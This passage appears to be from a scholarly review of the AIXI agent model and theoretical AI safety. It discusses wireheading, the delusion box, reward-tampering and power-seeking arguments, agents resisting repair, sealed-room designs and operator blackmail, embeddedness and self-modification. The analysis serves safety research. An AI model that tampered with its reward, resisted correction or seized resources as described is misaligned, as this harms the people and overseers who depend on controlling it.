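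Yudkowsky had argued on another mailing list, SL4, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel (Dixon-Luinenburg, 2020). In 2012, replying to the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, he wrote that Hutter had come to realise, after discussions with Singularity Institute staff, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". A forum member who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, and Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

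Yudkowsky replied that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions he had accepted, but added that he himself might be misremembering. He clearly remembered Hutter responding to the concern with an equation for a version of AIXI so short-sighted that it would stay in its box pressing its reward button unless it expected a disturbance in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman had appeared to support the story, but the conversation Shulman recalled overhearing was with Schmidhuber.

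The published record doesn't settle what the two men said in private. It shows that before 2012 Hutter had accepted manipulation and threats as likely, but not that AIXI would kill its users. In a 2020 paper with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi, he made the stronger claim that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its reward. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of AIXI, but it isn't evidence of what Hutter said eight years earlier.

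### The delusion box

Hutter had referred readers to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which splits the environment into the ordinary world (the inner environment) and a *delusion box* between that world and the agent. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs this program on the world's observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

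Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per cycle, because the agent can program it to show a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1,

where Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work earns the maximum if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71. If it also earns only 0.6 when there is no box, a probability above 0.6 is already enough.

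Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner, such as AIXI | Reward | Yes, to show itself a reward of 1 in every cycle |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Yes, to show itself the observations that count as success |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to replace the world with a predictable sequence |
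| Knowledge seeker | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because it learns little from observations it has written itself |

The goal seeker has no reward signal, but even a small chance that the box exists can lead it to use the box. Its utility halves with each cycle of delay. If reaching the goal takes 20 cycles and faking it with the box takes 5, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 32,768. Replacing reward with a goal therefore doesn't solve the problem if the agent judges success by its own observations.

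A tampering agent need not become passive either. The reinforcement learner changes only the reward and still receives all its other information about the world. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can replace the agent's code with that of a "simpleton", which always makes the box show a reward of 0. The original agent can give itself the full reward as long as it keeps its own code. Its best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to preserve its code, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from repairing it.

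Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, though they give proofs where they can. The conclusion rests on the premises that the agent's utility depends on inputs it can rewrite and that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists. They also conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for general intelligence, since it behaves as intended. This is less convincing, because such an agent has no more reason than AIXI to do what people want, and it might experiment on people to gain knowledge.

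Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion in the same year with an argument that doesn't need a special box. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarise it, an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably. The premise is that reward is a physical event in the world. People use it as a sign that the agent has done well, but the agent maximises the sign itself, and choosing better occasions for reward doesn't change this. One response was to assume that nobody would build advanced AI this way. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* set reward maximisers aside for this reason and considered only agents that value states of affairs.

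### How an agent could discover where its reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a capable agent would discover on its own that it can tamper with its reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

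After some time, two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: its reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the first hypothesis. From then on, it maximises the number the camera sees.

An agent that plans far ahead risks little by running the test compared with what it could gain. If honest work earns 0.7 per cycle and a paper with a 1 on it would earn 1, a failed test loses at most 0.7, while a successful one gains 0.3 in every later cycle, or 3,000 in total over 10,000 cycles. The test is therefore worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above about 1 in 4,300.

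The agent then has to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. It can never be certain that the camera is safe, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would outcompete people for all the usable energy on Earth.

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

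1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its reward is the physical signal.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible and costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
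6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game if winning is possible.

The first four explain why the agent would want to tamper, and the last two explain why it would succeed and people could not stop it. The argument depends heavily on the third. Cohen admits that it probably fails for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, because "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer that simulates chess. If the physical hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, its weight is about a million times smaller, and the agent in the example would run the test only if it had roughly 2.4 million cycles left. Cohen replies that most useful agents will have to model the real world anyway, so describing the physical source of reward will take them few extra bits. This seems plausible, but the number of extra bits is a guess.

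The fourth assumption depends on the horizon. With only one cycle left after the test, the camera hypothesis would need a probability above 0.7. A short-sighted agent may therefore never run the test.

Cohen estimated the chance of human extinction from such agents at 39% or more, by adding up what he considered optimistic probabilities for every way humanity might survive. These probabilities, including the chance that governments will enforce a ban, are personal judgements, so the estimate is no more reliable than they are.

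The main objection is that rewards used in training need not become the trained system's goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded the reward, so a system that learned to win at chess might try to win at chess rather than to get reward. Most people, for example, don't try to maximise the dopamine in their brains. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of new video games. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. He thinks an agent that has learned this strategy would use it elsewhere too. He considers people a poor comparison because many human desires are innate, not learned from reward.

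One commenter replied that a monk may know that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still refuse to try them, because the monk doesn't want to become someone who pursues narcotics. Cohen's example shows that a very capable learner must be able to reason about the source of its reward, but not that it will make reward its goal in every situation. AIXI always does, because it maximises reward by definition.

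The formal results therefore don't transfer directly to today's systems. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that developers train frontier systems mainly to predict the next token, a small piece of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Neither method makes a system search for the actions with the highest expected reward, as AIXI's formula does, so the results don't imply that these systems will try to seize control of their rewards, only that choosing the rewards carefully is not enough to prevent it. If training produced a system that planned over long periods to maximise its reward and could reach the process that generates it, that system would have the incentive Dai described.

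### Learning what to value

Dewey proposed replacing the reward maximiser with a *value learner*. Its designers don't have to know the right utility function, but they do have to specify what counts as evidence about it. The agent rates each possible future history h by

Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over the candidate utility functions U,

where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in h.

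A robot that serves drinks shows how much the rule for evidence matters. The person it serves is equally likely to want coffee or tea. The robot's coffee is worth 1 to someone who wants coffee, its tea is worth 0.6 to someone who wants tea, and the wrong drink is worth nothing. If the robot asks a neutral question and serves the drink the person names, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. It could also ask a leading question, to which everyone who wants coffee and four out of five people who want tea will answer "coffee".

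If the robot assumes that people want whatever they say they want, the leading question is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the robot manipulates the person. Under a better rule, the answer "coffee" is weak evidence after a leading question. The probability that the person really wants coffee is then only 5/9, so the leading question is worth 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56, and the robot asks the neutral question.

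*Value learners and wireheading*, a reply to Dewey, explains that a value learner cannot tamper in the traditional sense, because its utility function is not stored in a physical place where rewriting it would help. The probabilities P(U | h) fix in advance which events can change its goals, and how. This is correct, but it means that preventing manipulation depends entirely on those probabilities. If the designer overlooks a form of manipulation when specifying them, the agent will have a reason to use it.

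### Goals about the world

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was closer to what Dai had asked for. The agent infers a model of the environment from its history and calculates its utility from the state of that model. If a cleaning robot covers its camera with a picture of a clean floor, its model should still contain the dirty floor, so covering the camera should not raise its utility. Muehlhauser and Hibbard list three conditions for this to work: the agent needs some knowledge of its environment beforehand, it must use a utility function instead of a reward, and designers must define that function in terms of the agent's model.

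The approach requires an accurate model. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has worse problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. Designers also have to specify which part of the model represents the floor, but they cannot know in advance what a learned model will look like. This is still Dai's problem of the internal states of arbitrary programs. Requiring prior knowledge makes the problem easier by giving up some of AIXI's generality.

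*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when agents have an incentive to tamper with their reward and which design changes remove that incentive. An agent can change the function that calculates its reward, or it can corrupt the information the function receives. One way to prevent the first kind of tampering is to have the agent judge all future events by its present reward function. A cleaning robot that values clean floors then gains nothing by rewriting the function to value dirty ones, because its present function would give dirty floors a low score.

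Such a robot can still corrupt the inputs with a picture of a clean floor. Cohen objects that Everitt and colleagues' remedy requires a known environment, so someone would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. He also doubts that an agent with a known reward function would tamper with the function itself, since it need not model that function as something it can change.

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter introduced the most general version of AIXI with goals other than reward. They replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts, and proved that an optimal policy exists whenever that function is continuous. They were partly motivated by safety. They think AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, so a utility function that users can specify seemed preferable.

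Wyeth and Hutter's theorem lets us define such agents, but it doesn't make them safe. A history contains only what the agent did and perceived, and Ring and Orseau's goal seeker also had a utility function over its observations. Wyeth and Hutter's utility function can depend on actions too, so it could give a low value to histories in which the agent programs the delusion box, but the designers would need to recognise every such action beforehand.

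Most of Wyeth and Hutter's paper deals with the probability that goes missing when programs in the universal prior stop producing percepts. In the earlier example with the string 1111, the missing probability was 4/22, and a 1 followed with probability 17/22. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, and then its utility function must also assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance. The probability of a 1 could then be anything from 17/22 to 21/22, and a cautious agent would use whichever value in that range is worst for it.

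They illustrate the death interpretation with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the interaction has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

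### An agent in a sealed room

Another repair keeps the reward signal but limits what the agent can gain by tampering. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose putting the computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent works in episodes of fixed length and maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends. The agent has therefore received all the reward it is maximising before anything it says or does can affect the outside world, so taking over the world would gain it nothing.

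The agent could still mistakenly believe that its reward depends on events outside the room, because a model that says so might also fit its experience. If it planned with that model, it would have a reason to influence those events through the operator. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises models for the memory they need, and the agent plans with the single most probable model. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true one, because it has to represent more of the world. Under this assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models can be made as close to 1 as desired.

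To avoid dangerous experiments, the agent doesn't explore by itself. Instead, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

The safety result depends on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is weak. On a public leaderboard of learning programs, those that performed above the median used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but is little evidence about the particular models in question. The theorem also covers only the long run. For the agent's early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make plans there, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

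Even a harmless agent may not be helpful, because it is rewarded for convincing the operator, not for being right. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because the operators can learn from a faulty proposal and, in the next episode, ask the agent for the best argument against a new one. The agent might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening the outside world. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, since the agent can act outside only through the operator. This works only if the operator notices what the agent's advice would lead to.

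### Hutter's talk of 2024

Hutter reviewed several of these repairs in a talk, "ASI Safety via AIXI". He says in the abstract that the talk is informal but that "all claims are backed up by rigorous math". A forum member posted a transcript under the title *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. In the transcript, Hutter compares wireheading to taking drugs, as he did in 2005, but no longer says that AIXI would probably resist.

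According to the forum member, Hutter cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably wirehead. He invited students to prove or disprove his conjecture that such an agent would still protect itself and acquire power. The conjecture is more cautious than the 2020 paper's claim that AIXI's pursuit of power "follows straightforwardly" from maximising reward. The forum member guessed instead that the agent would change itself until it needed almost no resources, which would amount to suicide in eternal bliss. That guess doesn't fit AIXI well, because AIXI counts every reward up to its horizon. If the horizon is long, it has a reason to make sure those rewards arrive.

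Hutter described several ways to make agents safer. Randomising the reward function makes it harder for an agent to optimise one flawed goal too strongly. A pessimistic agent considers the worst that could follow from an action and leaves risky decisions to a mentor, so it may never run the experiment with the camera. He also mentioned short-sighted agents like the one in the sealed room.

Hutter also suggested an agent that prefers to stop functioning if it becomes too powerful. All its rewards are negative, while death counts as zero. A weak agent has no way to end its own existence, so it does its work to make its rewards less negative, but a superhuman agent would find a way. Hutter saw an advantage over an ordinary tripwire, which a clever agent might disable, because this agent has an incentive to stop.

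In Wyeth and Hutter's example of two actions, subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe action is now worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent chooses the action that is likely to kill it. But the suggestion depends on the agent treating missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. A cautious agent that treated the missing probability as ignorance would have to allow for the worst possible rewards continuing, and would try to stay alive.

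## An agent that is part of its own world

An agent can prefer not to exist only if it can consider not existing, and AIXI's definition makes that difficult. The definition describes the agent and the environment as two separate machines. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it. Nothing else passes between them, so the environment cannot read the agent's memory, slow its calculations or change its formula. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

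Any real machine is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world it reasons about, and that world can copy, change or destroy it. AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, so critics call it "Cartesian", after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. This separation was already standard in reinforcement learning, but Hutter defined AIXI so exactly that the consequences of the separation are easy to see.

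### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs. A program for a world that contains an AIXI machine would have to compute the machine's actions, which no program can do. If some program could forecast every action AIXI takes, a second program could use those forecasts to run a world that rewards AIXI only for taking other actions. This world would be computable, so AIXI could learn its rule, at least with a reasonable reference machine. AIXI would then stop taking the forecast actions, and the first program's forecasts would be wrong.

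A program can guess AIXI's actions and keep improving its guesses, but Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that the guesses are certain to settle only for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. The margin helps partly because, when two actions are worth exactly the same, their estimated values may keep switching order forever.

AIXItl is computable but too slow to simulate itself. It runs all its candidate policies in every cycle, so no single policy has time to repeat the whole calculation.

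This does no harm in most environments, because a program that models the world receives the agent's actions as input and never has to predict them. It matters when the world contains a copy of the agent or can change the agent.

### A game against a copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky promised the AGI mailing list a challenge that AIXItl would fail. The challenge had to be physically possible to set up and had to seem fair. Success would be measured only by reward, to keep the argument about AI morals out of it. AIXItl would be compared with a human mind running as a program within the same limits t and l.

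Before the task was revealed, Legg guessed that it involved Gödel's theorem. He thought the agent might have to say whether mathematical statements were true, including some of the kind Kurt Gödel constructed. If a formal system such as *Principia Mathematica* is consistent, Gödel's statement for that system is true, but the system cannot prove it. Some people conclude from this that human minds can see truths that machines cannot.

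Yudkowsky replied that this contest was not the challenge, and that AIXItl would win it. Nobody knows by pure deduction that the *Principia* is consistent. People infer it by induction from not having found a contradiction, and AIXItl can do the same. The *Principia* can itself prove the remaining step, "if the system is consistent, the statement is true". He expected AIXItl to begin with rules like those of the *Principia*, lose reward on the first Gödel statement and adopt a richer set. People might do worse, because someone used to answering "true" could give that answer to "this person will never call this statement true", and so make the statement false.

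The simplest form of his actual challenge was one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky later used in *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a player receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 2 |

If both players run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they must make the same choice, so both get 3 or both get 2. A simulated person who knows this can reason that cooperating is better.

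AIXItl evaluates actions using world models that take its action as an external input. A program that models the room with both machines in it computes the copy's move internally but reads the agent's move as input, so changing the agent's move doesn't change the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, so defecting is better by 2 for any p. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and get 2.

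AIXItl misses that a single calculation determines both moves. It treats its own move as free and its copy's move as a fact about the world, and none of its policies has enough time to discover the connection by simulating the copy.

Yudkowsky admitted that AIXItl might cooperate by accident. Its hypotheses also include *mirror worlds*, in which the other player somehow repeats whatever the agent does. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting in a mirror world and 2 less in an ordinary one, so AIXItl will cooperate if mirror worlds have a combined weight above 2/3.

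Playing many rounds makes this more likely. Suppose both players have defected so far, and the agent gives a weight of 1/4 to the mirror world and 3/4 to a world where the other player always defects. Cooperating once lowers its payoff by 2 in the second world but raises it by 1 in every remaining round in the mirror world, so trying it is worthwhile with seven or more rounds left. Both copies reach this conclusion at the same moment, see each other cooperate, and keep cooperating because the mirror theory, though false, always predicts correctly.

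This weakens the challenge as a claim about repeated games. The false theory would fail once the copies received different information and no longer matched. Yudkowsky expected that in more complicated cooperative tasks AIXItl would settle on a poor strategy, but he said he hadn't proved it.

### The Golden Law

Yudkowsky generalized the example into a rule he called the Golden Law. An agent's decision is correlated with those of all similar decision processes, wherever they run, so the agent should evaluate an action as if it were choosing the output of all of them at once. The rule doesn't require altruism, since each player may care only about its own payoff.

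The philosopher and computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had earlier called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes it as cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Dai pointed out to Yudkowsky that game theorists don't generally accept it. Yudkowsky answered with Dai's own definition of expected utility, which weights each possible state of the world by its probability *if the agent chooses the action*. If the agent cooperates, the probability that its copy cooperates is 1.

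The players need not be identical. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 2r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 3r, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/6. With these payoffs, the agent does better by defecting against a stranger who matches its choice 60% of the time.

An orthodox game theorist would object to the calculation because the agent's choice is only evidence of its copy's choice and doesn't influence it. The copy's choice doesn't depend on any signal from the agent, and defecting yields 2 more whichever choice the copy makes. On this view, cooperating players get more reward only because the game favours a certain kind of player. Yudkowsky measures success by reward, which rules out this defence, so anyone who thinks a rational agent can deserve to lose will find the challenge unfair.

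A participant in a later forum discussion objected that Yudkowsky had chosen games that suited his argument, and that for each game in which recognising a copy helps, there are others in which it makes no difference or does harm. Another participant replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The game is standard, but an exact copy is not a standard opponent, because people never meet exact copies of themselves. Programs are easy to copy, though, so such an opponent is less artificial for AIXItl than for a person. The critic is right that a few games cannot establish a whole theory of decision, but one fair game is enough to show that AIXItl isn't the best possible program for every physical situation.

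Programs can also cooperate without being copies of each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, study a single round of the game between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove S, and both cooperate. FairBot still defects against a program that always defects.

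### An agent that does not expect to die

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) considered damage to the agent rather than copies of it. In "Solomonoff Cartesianism" he gave three symptoms of AIXI's separation from the world: it acts as if it were immortal, it has preferences only about its own percepts, and it has no concept of improving itself. *The Problem with AIXI*, which followed, is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

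Bensinger's main example is an AIXI robot holding an anvil over its own head. The robot may have an excellent model of its body and correctly predict that the anvil will flatten it. But AIXI's formula assumes that in every later cycle AIXI will still receive a percept and choose the best action, and no hypothesis about the environment can change this assumption. If the robot has noticed dirt on its camera lens, it might expect to see more clearly after the anvil destroys the lens.

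Whether the robot drops the anvil depends on the weights it gives to worlds it has no experience of. Suppose it now earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle. In some worlds, smashing the case raises the reward to 1 for ever, a gain of 0.4 per cycle. In others, it lowers the reward to 0 for ever, a loss of 0.6 per cycle. The robot therefore drops the anvil if the worlds with the higher reward have more than 1.5 times the weight of the others. If nothing it has seen so far bears on the question, its reference machine determines the relative weights of these worlds.

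Bensinger goes too far in saying that AIXI has no concept of death. For an agent that only maximizes reward, a world that gives 0 reward forever is as bad as death, and programs that stop producing percepts are an even closer equivalent. His objection is stronger as a point about learning. An agent can never learn from the end of its own percepts. People learn that they will die by seeing others die and recognizing that they are the same kind of thing. AIXI can observe the destruction of an identical robot, but it treats this as just another event in the environment, because its own percepts continue.

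Xia suggests giving the agent more data about itself. A scanner could sweep over AIXItl's transistors and report their states as percepts. Bensinger replies that AIXItl would learn to predict the scanner's reports very well, but still wouldn't conclude that damage to those transistors could change how it chooses its next action.

Xia then proposes training. People could lower the reward a little whenever the robot lifted the anvil or went near a cliff, and a Solomonoff inductor that has met eight dangers ought to recognise the ninth. Bensinger has three answers:

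- The agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, so it won't fear a danger that they would miss.
- Small penalties near the edge say little about what is at the bottom of the cliff. The agent may think it possible that there is a great reward there, and jump to find out.
- The agent can see that penalties arrive when a hand moves towards a button. Once the hand is gone, it has a reason to test whether the penalties have gone too.

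Much larger penalties might work, but to deter the robot from every gamble, the expected penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward it could earn up to its horizon. Avoiding that penalty could then dominate everything it did. Xia considers starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will expect to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger doubts that this false belief would leave AIXI's other beliefs unaffected.

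Hutter was less worried, according to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him. He thought the anvil would not matter in practice because an agent can watch itself through its own camera, just as a person writing on paper sees both the words and the hand holding the pen. AIXI would find patterns in the visible results of its actions and use them to model its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions.

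The disagreement is about that exception. In a related discussion, another defender of AIXI imagined a hypothesis that simulates the whole room, including the light, the mirror, the robot's camera and the voltages on its input wires. He argued at first that AIXI could then account for everything about the robot, but he found a gap when he worked through the details. The simulation can follow the physics as far as the robot's input wires, but the voltage on its output wire comes from AIXI's formula, not the simulated circuits. If a laser cut the simulated robot in half between its input and output wires, the formula would still supply an output.

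An approximation of AIXI could therefore learn a lot about its own body. It could learn that heat ruins cameras and that a broken arm can't lift things, which would give it a reason to protect its camera and arm. Its memory chips are a harder case, because the hypotheses that predict its percepts don't include the fact that the chips carry out its reasoning.

Another commenter asked whether this meant no one was intelligent before neuroscience. People avoided cliffs long before they knew what brains do, even though many believed in immortal souls. But people inherit a fear of heights, while AIXI starts with no fears. The anvil problem is therefore serious for an agent that learns everything from scratch, but less so for a machine whose designers build in some caution.

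### An agent that cannot rewrite itself

In 2014 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, considered what would happen if someone connected AIXItl to a physical body. His example was a game that a robot can win only by changing its own program in advance.

The following game has the same feature. An inspector reads a robot's program today and pays it 10 if the program is certain to hand over 1 tomorrow. A robot that can edit its code adds an instruction to hand over the 1 and finishes with 9. AIXItl cannot add the instruction. By tomorrow the inspector will already have decided whether to pay the 10, so AIXItl will prefer to keep the 1. The inspector can see this in the code, so it pays AIXItl nothing.

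Soares discussed two ways to connect AIXItl to the body. If its output controls only the motors, it cannot change its program and loses the game. If its output goes into its own program memory, it can rewrite itself, but after the first rewrite it is no longer AIXItl, so Hutter's theorems no longer apply. The rewritten agent might not even keep a model of its environment.

One critic replied that such an agent would almost certainly wreck itself at once, as would any agent that started to edit its code without knowing what the edits do. The robot that wins has a different advantage, which is that its designer knew the rules of the game. Another critic proposed a wrapper that would save a copy of AIXItl, run a temporary program that AIXItl had written, and then restore the copy. This would let AIXItl act through programs of its own design. But AIXItl still wouldn't know that it might die,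 and an inspector who insisted on an empty backup could defeat it.

Soares accepted that some variant of AIXItl might learn to win. He said he was disputing the idea that AIXItl would be an ideal agent if somebody could build it, not Solomonoff induction, and he thought it simpler to study self-modification in a model made for the purpose. He also gave a smaller example without an inspector. AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its own reasoning, but it would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them, because it assumes it will always reason as AIXItl does.

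### Putting the agent inside the environment

By then Orseau and Ring had already proposed a more radical alternative. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they removed the separation between agent and environment in two stages.

In the first stage, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but a separate, unlimited computer still runs the code. In each cycle the agent proposes its next version, which the environment may accept, damage or replace. The agent can now in principle predict that people will update its software. Orseau and Ring note that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can do this.

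This already rules out a universally best agent, even in the long run. An environment that can read the agent's code can give one particular program a reward of 0 forever and every other program a reward of 1, and such an environment exists for every agent.

In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent is then a set of bits that changes by the same laws as everything else, and it can think only as fast as the world around it allows. Let π₁ be its initial bits and πₜ its state at time t. The value of what has happened so far is

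V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ],

where ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility of the history and γₜ is the weight of time t. AIXI's formula has a max for each future action, and this one has none. The only choice is the initial program, which the programmers pick from all programs of at most l bits. After that, physics decides.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells with a pattern inside it that serves as its heart, and moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Utility is 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Suppose the heart of program A survives each step with probability 0.9, so it lasts 9 more steps on average. Program B spends three steps building a shield, with a survival probability of 0.8 in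 each, and afterwards survives each step with probability 0.99. B lasts about 53 steps on average, so it is the better program, even though it need not contain a statement of the goal.

Here the anvil needs no special treatment, because a program that destroys its own heart scores badly. But the theory lacks nearly everything that made AIXI informative. It has no fixed actions or percepts, no description of how the best program learns, and no clear way to tell which cells still count as the agent after a few steps. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

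### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

MIRI researchers found a way to keep most of AIXI while letting the agent appear in its own hypotheses. They used a *reflective oracle*, the imaginary device that Kim and Lee later needed for AIQI.

1. A program gives the oracle the code of any program M and a number p, and asks whether M prints a 1 with probability greater than p. M may use the oracle too.
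2. The oracle says yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
3. Now suppose a troublesome program asks about itself, with p = 1/2, and does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always says yes, the program never prints a 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always says no, the program always prints a 1, and the answer is wrong again.
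4. Suppose instead that the oracle says yes half the time. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule in step 2 permits a random answer.

A fixed-point theorem, of the kind used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, shows that the oracle can give consistent answers about all programs at once.

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that can query the oracle. To find a probability, it queries the oracle on whether the value is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the value down to within about a thousandth. It can also query which of two actions has the higher expected reward. The agent is therefore a program that uses the oracle. A world that contains the agent is also such a program, so it has positive weight in the agent's prior.

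This solves an old problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in a repeated game end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof requires each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", a positive probability on the other players' real strategies. This is hard to arrange, because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. If each player considers only computable opponents, for example, its own best response may be uncomputable, and the other players' priors then give that strategy zero probability.

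In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains all the computable ones and also the best responses of Bayesian players to them. Purely Bayesian players can still fail to learn, because a bad prior can lead them to avoid useful experiments. The researchers therefore used *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They proved that such agents come as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium, even if the agents don't know the game at the start.

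Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. A program can approximate one reflective oracle with steadily improving guesses, so reflective AIXI is in one respect easier to compute than AIXI. But it still assumes unlimited computing power. An agent with that power gains nothing from a faster processor, so the theory doesn't yet explain how the agent would treat self-improvement.

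Reflective AIXI also does not give Yudkowsky the answer he wanted. The only Nash equilibrium in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses now include its copy, so it can predict the copy's move correctly, but it chooses actions the same way as before. It can still defect because it holds the copy's move fixed while it compares its own two actions.

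### Agents that predict their own actions

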